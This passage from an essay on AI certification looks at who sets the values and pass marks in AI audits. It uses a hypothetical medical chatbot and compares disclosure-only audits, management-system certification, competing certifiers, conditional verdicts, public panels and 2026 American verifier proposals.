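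| Report conditionally | "If you think a dangerous answer is more than 12.5 times as bad as no answer, this chatbot is better than the printed guide. If you think it is less than 12.5 times as bad, the guide is better." | Each reader, within a comparison the evaluator chose |
| Ask the public | "Fails the standard set by a panel of 60 residents, which allows at most 1% dangerous answers in any language." | The panel |

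All five certificates are accurate. But a hospital that saw only the Open Access certificate would probably buy the chatbot, and one that saw only the residents' verdict probably wouldn't.

### Publish the numbers without a pass mark

New York City has tried this with hiring software. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7.

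The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and comply, although it might be breaking other laws against discrimination. The city still made a value judgment by requiring auditors to count sex and race but not age or disability. It left job applicants, employers and courts to decide whether a ratio of 0.7 is acceptable.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because the rules cover only tools that largely replace human judgment or count for more than any other factor, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies.

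In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites the law as one whose scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

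Most of this comes from poor drafting and enforcement, and a law with a pass mark could have failed in the same way. An employer with a poor ratio has a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool, since publishing the figure could help someone sue. A pass mark would probably strengthen that incentive. But without one, the figures help only people who know how to use them. A hospital pharmacist can compare a 1.2% error rate with the alternatives, but a rejected job applicant who finds a ratio of 0.7 on a company's website may not know whether it is bad, and can't do much about it alone.

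### Certify the company's management

ISO/IEC 42001 leaves most of the value judgment to the developer. A developer that wants the certificate must have criteria for separating acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, which the standard doesn't supply. It must also list which of the standard's controls it uses and justify leaving out any others. The auditor then checks that the developer's management system meets the standard's requirements and that the developer follows that system.

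The chatbot's developer could therefore pass by deciding that dangerous answers to 5% of questions were acceptable, recording its reasons and reviewing the figure every quarter. A rival that set its limit at 0.1% but skipped the reviews could fail. An alert auditor might question the 5%, but the standard sets no maximum that the auditor could enforce.

Certifying management does have one advantage over testing a model, because models keep changing. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, based on interviews with professional AI evaluators, points out that a system that passed last month may behave differently today. A test result for the old version may then be useless, whereas a company with good procedures should retest the new one. Anthropic's certificate, the best-known example, gives customers some reason to expect that the company will do this.

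The general rules for management-system certifiers forbid companies to put the certifier's mark on a product or its packaging, so that people don't read the certificate as a verdict on the product. But a chatbot has no packaging, and a badge on the company's website may have much the same effect as a mark on a package.

### Name the values and let certifiers compete

Kosher certification shows how a private certifier can apply openly contested values and still be widely trusted. The law professor Timothy Lytton describes in *Kosher* (2013) how a trade once notorious for fraud became reliable. Hundreds of agencies now certify food in the United States, and not all apply the same rules. Some accept gelatin from animals that others consider forbidden. Each agency has its own symbol, so shoppers can look for the one whose standards they share.

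Lytton credits other factors besides competition. Observant shoppers care a great deal about mistakes and tell each other about them, and many inspectors share their faith. The agencies also depend on one another, because a biscuit certified by one agency may contain oil certified by another. If the oil's certifier gets careless, other agencies can stop accepting ingredients it certifies, and its clients will then want a different certifier.

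New York State's experience with kosher food shows why a government should be careful about choosing between such standards. For decades, the state's law against kosher fraud defined "kosher" by Orthodox rules. The owners of a Long Island butcher's shop supervised by a Conservative rabbi sued, and in 2002 a federal appeals court struck down the law because the state had taken a side in a religious disagreement. In 2004 the state passed a new law that makes sellers disclose who certified their food and leaves shoppers to decide whether that certifier is good enough.

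An AI market could work similarly, with certifiers that openly state their priorities. One might put the availability of medical advice first, another the prevention of poisonings, and a third equal treatment of patients who speak different languages.

But developers could shop around for an easy certifier. The chatbot passes the Open Access Standard, which allows up to 1% dangerous answers. It would fail both a standard that allowed only 0.5% and one that required similar error rates in every language. The developer would advertise the pass and never apply for the other two. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage-backed securities paid agencies to rate the securities and could favour whichever agency offered the best rating, with disastrous results.

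Kosher shoppers limit this problem because the person who reads the symbol is usually the person who would eat the forbidden gelatin. When a hospital buys a medical chatbot, however, patients suffer from its mistakes, and they may never see the certificate. Kosher agencies also depend on one another, which might be easier to reproduce in AI certification. Many companies build products on the same few AI models, so a certifier of a banking chatbot could refuse to rely on a careless certifier of the underlying model.

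The approach also assumes that people with different values can each choose a different product. This works for biscuits, but if a model could help someone start an epidemic, choosing a chatbot with a stricter certificate won't protect a cautious person while everyone else uses the dangerous one.

### Give a verdict for each set of values

An evaluator can also avoid choosing a set of values by stating what would follow from several. In *Hypothetical value judgements*, the philosopher Schurz recommends this form for scientific advice generally. The expert takes a goal from the people who will use the advice, works out the best way to achieve it, and reports, "If you accept this goal, you should do this", together with the side effects. Users can check whether the assumed goal is theirs.

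Schurz insists on mentioning side effects because people readily agree to a goal before they know what else pursuing it would do. He says experts often left side effects out of their Covid-19 recommendations. He also requires the recommended action to be either necessary for the goal or the best way to reach it. Refusing every question would stop a medical chatbot from giving dangerous answers, but so would many less drastic measures.

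The certificate's figure of 12.5 comes from comparing the chatbot with the printed guide. For every 1,000 questions:

- The chatbot gives 6 dangerous answers, and the guide leads to 10.
- The chatbot leaves 70 questions unanswered, and the guide leaves 20.

Let *k* be the number of unanswered questions that would be as bad as one dangerous answer. The total harm is 6*k* + 70 for the chatbot and 10*k* + 20 for the guide, so the chatbot does less harm if *k* is greater than 12.5. A children's ward might put *k* at 100 and choose the chatbot, while a clinic that only answers questions about vitamins might put it at 5 and keep the guide.

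The best real example is probably the American government's estimate of the damage done by a tonne of carbon dioxide. Much of the damage lies far in the future, so the estimate depends heavily on the discount rate, which is how much less harm counts for each year it is delayed. Economists base the rate partly on market data, but it also involves a judgment about what people owe to later generations. In 2021 the government published average estimates of $14, $51 and $76 a tonne for emissions in 2020, using rates of 5%, 3% and 2.5%.

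The same example shows how conditional reporting can fail. Under President Trump's first administration, officials had used rates of 3% and 7% and counted only damage within the United States, which gave estimates of about $1 to $7. Each figure can be right given its assumptions, but whoever chooses the assumptions decides which figures readers see. Officials who must put one number into a cost-benefit calculation also tend to treat one estimate as the main one. Similarly, the chatbot's certificate leaves out the difference between English and Spanish, and readers who care about that difference can't work it out from the figure of 12.5.

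Inductive risk also remains. At 95% confidence, the chatbot's true rate of dangerous answers could be as high as about 1.05%. If it were that high, the guide would be better whatever value the reader gave to *k*, because the guide's measured rate is 1% and the chatbot also refuses more questions. Schurz argues that conditional statements can deal with this problem too, and an evaluator could print a separate verdict for each level of confidence. But three levels of confidence, three views about refusals and three views about equal treatment would produce 27 verdicts. A hospital with a good pharmacist might use them, but most people wouldn't read them. A regulator who has to allow or ban the chatbot would still need to pick one.

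### Take the values from the public

The philosopher S. Andrew Schroeder argues in *Democratic Values* (2021) that scientists who need to make value judgments should use the values of the public or its representatives. He thinks openness about values isn't enough, because most people can't work out what a study would have concluded under their own values. Scientists can't share everyone's values, but people who disagree with the values behind a result can still accept it if those values came from a fair democratic process, much as people accept a law they voted against.

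A certifier can sometimes take a limit directly from legislation. Where no law exists, it could ask a panel of ordinary people to choose one. In the imaginary example, the 60 residents hear from doctors, patients and the developer before choosing a limit, so they know more than people who answer a telephone poll. They apply the 1% limit to each language separately, so the chatbot fails even though its overall rate is 0.6%.

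Anna Alexandrova and Mark Fabian go further in *Democratising Measurement* (2022). They think the people affected should help design the measure as well as set the limit. They worked with Turn2us, a British charity that helps people in financial hardship, on a measure of well-being that clients, staff and researchers developed together. For the chatbot, patients and nurses might decide which mistakes count as dangerous. A patient might point out that an answer can be medically correct and still dangerous if a frightened parent would misread it.

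Commercial evaluators already design measures with others, usually the company that pays them. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI evaluation company, told Fathom that "a hundred percent of the time" she works with clients to define what counts as good. Clients know what their products are for, so this makes sense technically. But it can leave out everyone affected by the product who isn't paying for the test.

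AI developers have also asked the public what their models should do. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's suggestions. The resulting rules overlapped by roughly half with Anthropic's own, and a model trained on them showed less social bias in tests. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to judge possible answers. It compared their views with its Model Spec, then changed some parts of the document and rejected other suggestions. These consultations are useful, but the company chose the questions and kept the final decision. An evaluator that tests a model against the resulting rules applies public values only as far as the developer accepted them.

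The most serious objection is that the public can be wrong or unjust. In the early 1990s Oregon ranked medical treatments to decide which ones Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, should cover. It relied partly on a telephone survey in which about 1,000 residents judged how bad various symptoms and disabilities would be. In 1992 the federal government rejected the plan because the survey reflected stereotypes about disabled people and made their lives count for less. NICE's quality scores also come from public surveys, so the problem isn't limited to Oregon.

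Schroeder's answer is to filter out clearly unjust values, such as racist ones, before using the rest. This is surely right, but somebody has to do the filtering, and an evaluator who does it alone is again applying its own values. Taking the limits from existing law would be better. A panel could then decide how many dangerous answers to tolerate, but it couldn't tolerate more of them for Spanish speakers if the law forbids that kind of discrimination. People who think the law itself is unjust would still object, sometimes rightly.

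### Who would set the values under the American proposals?

In 2026 American politicians proposed that governments approve private "independent verification organisations" to assess AI systems or their developers. The idea resembles the licensing model associated with Gillian Hadfield, but the proposals differ a lot in how much the state would decide.

California's law began close to Hadfield's model and moved away from it. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the first version had the state attorney general approve private certifiers whose plans ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk". If a certified system hurt someone, a court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim could show otherwise. That would have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. A later version created a state commission to write standards for assessing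 AI. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed amendments in August that removed the commission and the state standards.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to write criteria by January 2028 for choosing verifiers, covering expertise, conflicts of interest and independence. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. Developers don't have to use a verifier, and the state must announce that its criteria aren't an endorsement of any AI system. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit counts as evidence but doesn't settle the case.

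California will accredit evaluators without saying how safe an AI system should be. A verifier could apply strict values, lax ones or its client's, if it was competent and independent. This keeps the state out of arguments about values, but anyone who reads "state-designated verifier" on a certificate could easily assume the state had approved the pass mark.

By contrast, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a bipartisan discussion draft from June, defines acceptable risk. Safeguards would have to be good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. The draft would also require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier at least every six months.

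That definition could justify very different limits, even though it sounds precise. If a verifier expects a model to produce benefits worth $500 billion and thinks a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, then the benefits outweigh the risk as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 5%. A verifier who expected only $50 billion in benefits would set the limit at 0.5%. Many people would consider a 4% chance of catastrophe appalling whatever the benefits, especially if the benefits went to shareholders and the catastrophe happened to everyone else, which the definition allows.

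The draft also limits which harms count. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that threatens death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, through routes such as weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks or a model that escapes control. The medical chatbot's dangerous answers would fall outside this definition, even if they killed 60 patients one at a time. A verifier could truthfully report that the developer's safeguards were acceptable under the law, and a hospital might well take that to mean the chatbot's medical answers were safe.

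The draft's sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would require very large developers to retain a licensed verifier to assess whether they achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI supports the bill.

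State bills make other choices about what to cover. Under the Ohio Legislature's *H. B. No. 628*, a would-be verifier names the risks it intends to check. A bill in the Virginia General Assembly aims to prevent personal injury and property damage, which seems to leave out a hiring tool that unfairly rejects people. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that there is little agreement on the key risks, so these differences aren't surprising.

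The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) focuses on who hires the evaluator. It proposes a federal clearinghouse, funded by voluntary company fees, that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. The clearinghouse's minimum benchmarks and standards would contain some of the values used in an audit, and the auditor would presumably supply the rest.

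| Proposal | Who would set the values? | Who would choose the evaluator? | Who could remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | The verifier, perhaps with its client | The developer, if it wants one | The state agency, or a developer who stops hiring it |
| June draft in Congress | Congress in general terms, then the verifier and the federal official who approves its plan | The developer, from a list of licensed verifiers | The federal official, or a developer who hires another verifier |
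| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse, through its minimum standards, and probably the auditor | The clearinghouse | Presumably the clearinghouse, by withdrawing accreditation |

### Who could remove the evaluator?

A developer that chooses its own verifier can also replace it. California's law bans payments that depend on the result, but a verifier can still hope to be hired again. The June draft would partly remedy this by requiring the official in charge to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out not to meet the standard. But the draft also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except in cases of wilful misconduct. Losing the licence would therefore be the main punishment for a careless verifier, and it might come only after the catastrophe.

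The clearinghouse deals with this problem better. If it assigned the auditors, a developer couldn't drop one for being too strict, and the pollution experiment in Gujarat gives some reason to expect more honest reports. Central funding could also reduce less obvious kinds of dependence. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate an attack involving OpenAI's agents. But companies would opt in to the fees, so the clearinghouse would need some way to attract the developers who most want to avoid a strict auditor.

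Taking power from developers gives more of it to officials. Under the June draft, the director of the federal AI standards centre would license verifiers and revoke their licences. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, and in 2026 the existing centre lost one director within days of hiring him. Expert panels could advise on licences but couldn't overrule the director. The clearinghouse's proposers want private auditors to do the testing partly because, they argue, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies' independence and exposed them to more partisan influence. But a politician who controlled the clearinghouse could change its standards or stop giving work to an auditor whose findings were unwelcome.

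California's rules leave room for similar pressure. When the agency decides whether to end a verifier's designation, it must consider any conduct that reasonably calls the verifier's "integrity, objectivity, or competence" into question. This is a sensible safeguard against fraud and bad work, but Sinclair Weeks also complained of a lack of objectivity when he tried to get rid of Allen Astin in 1953. A verifier that openly applied strict values could face the same complaint from an official who preferred lenient ones. The law would protect verifiers better if it required the agency to distinguish between distorting results and applying a published standard that an official dislikes.
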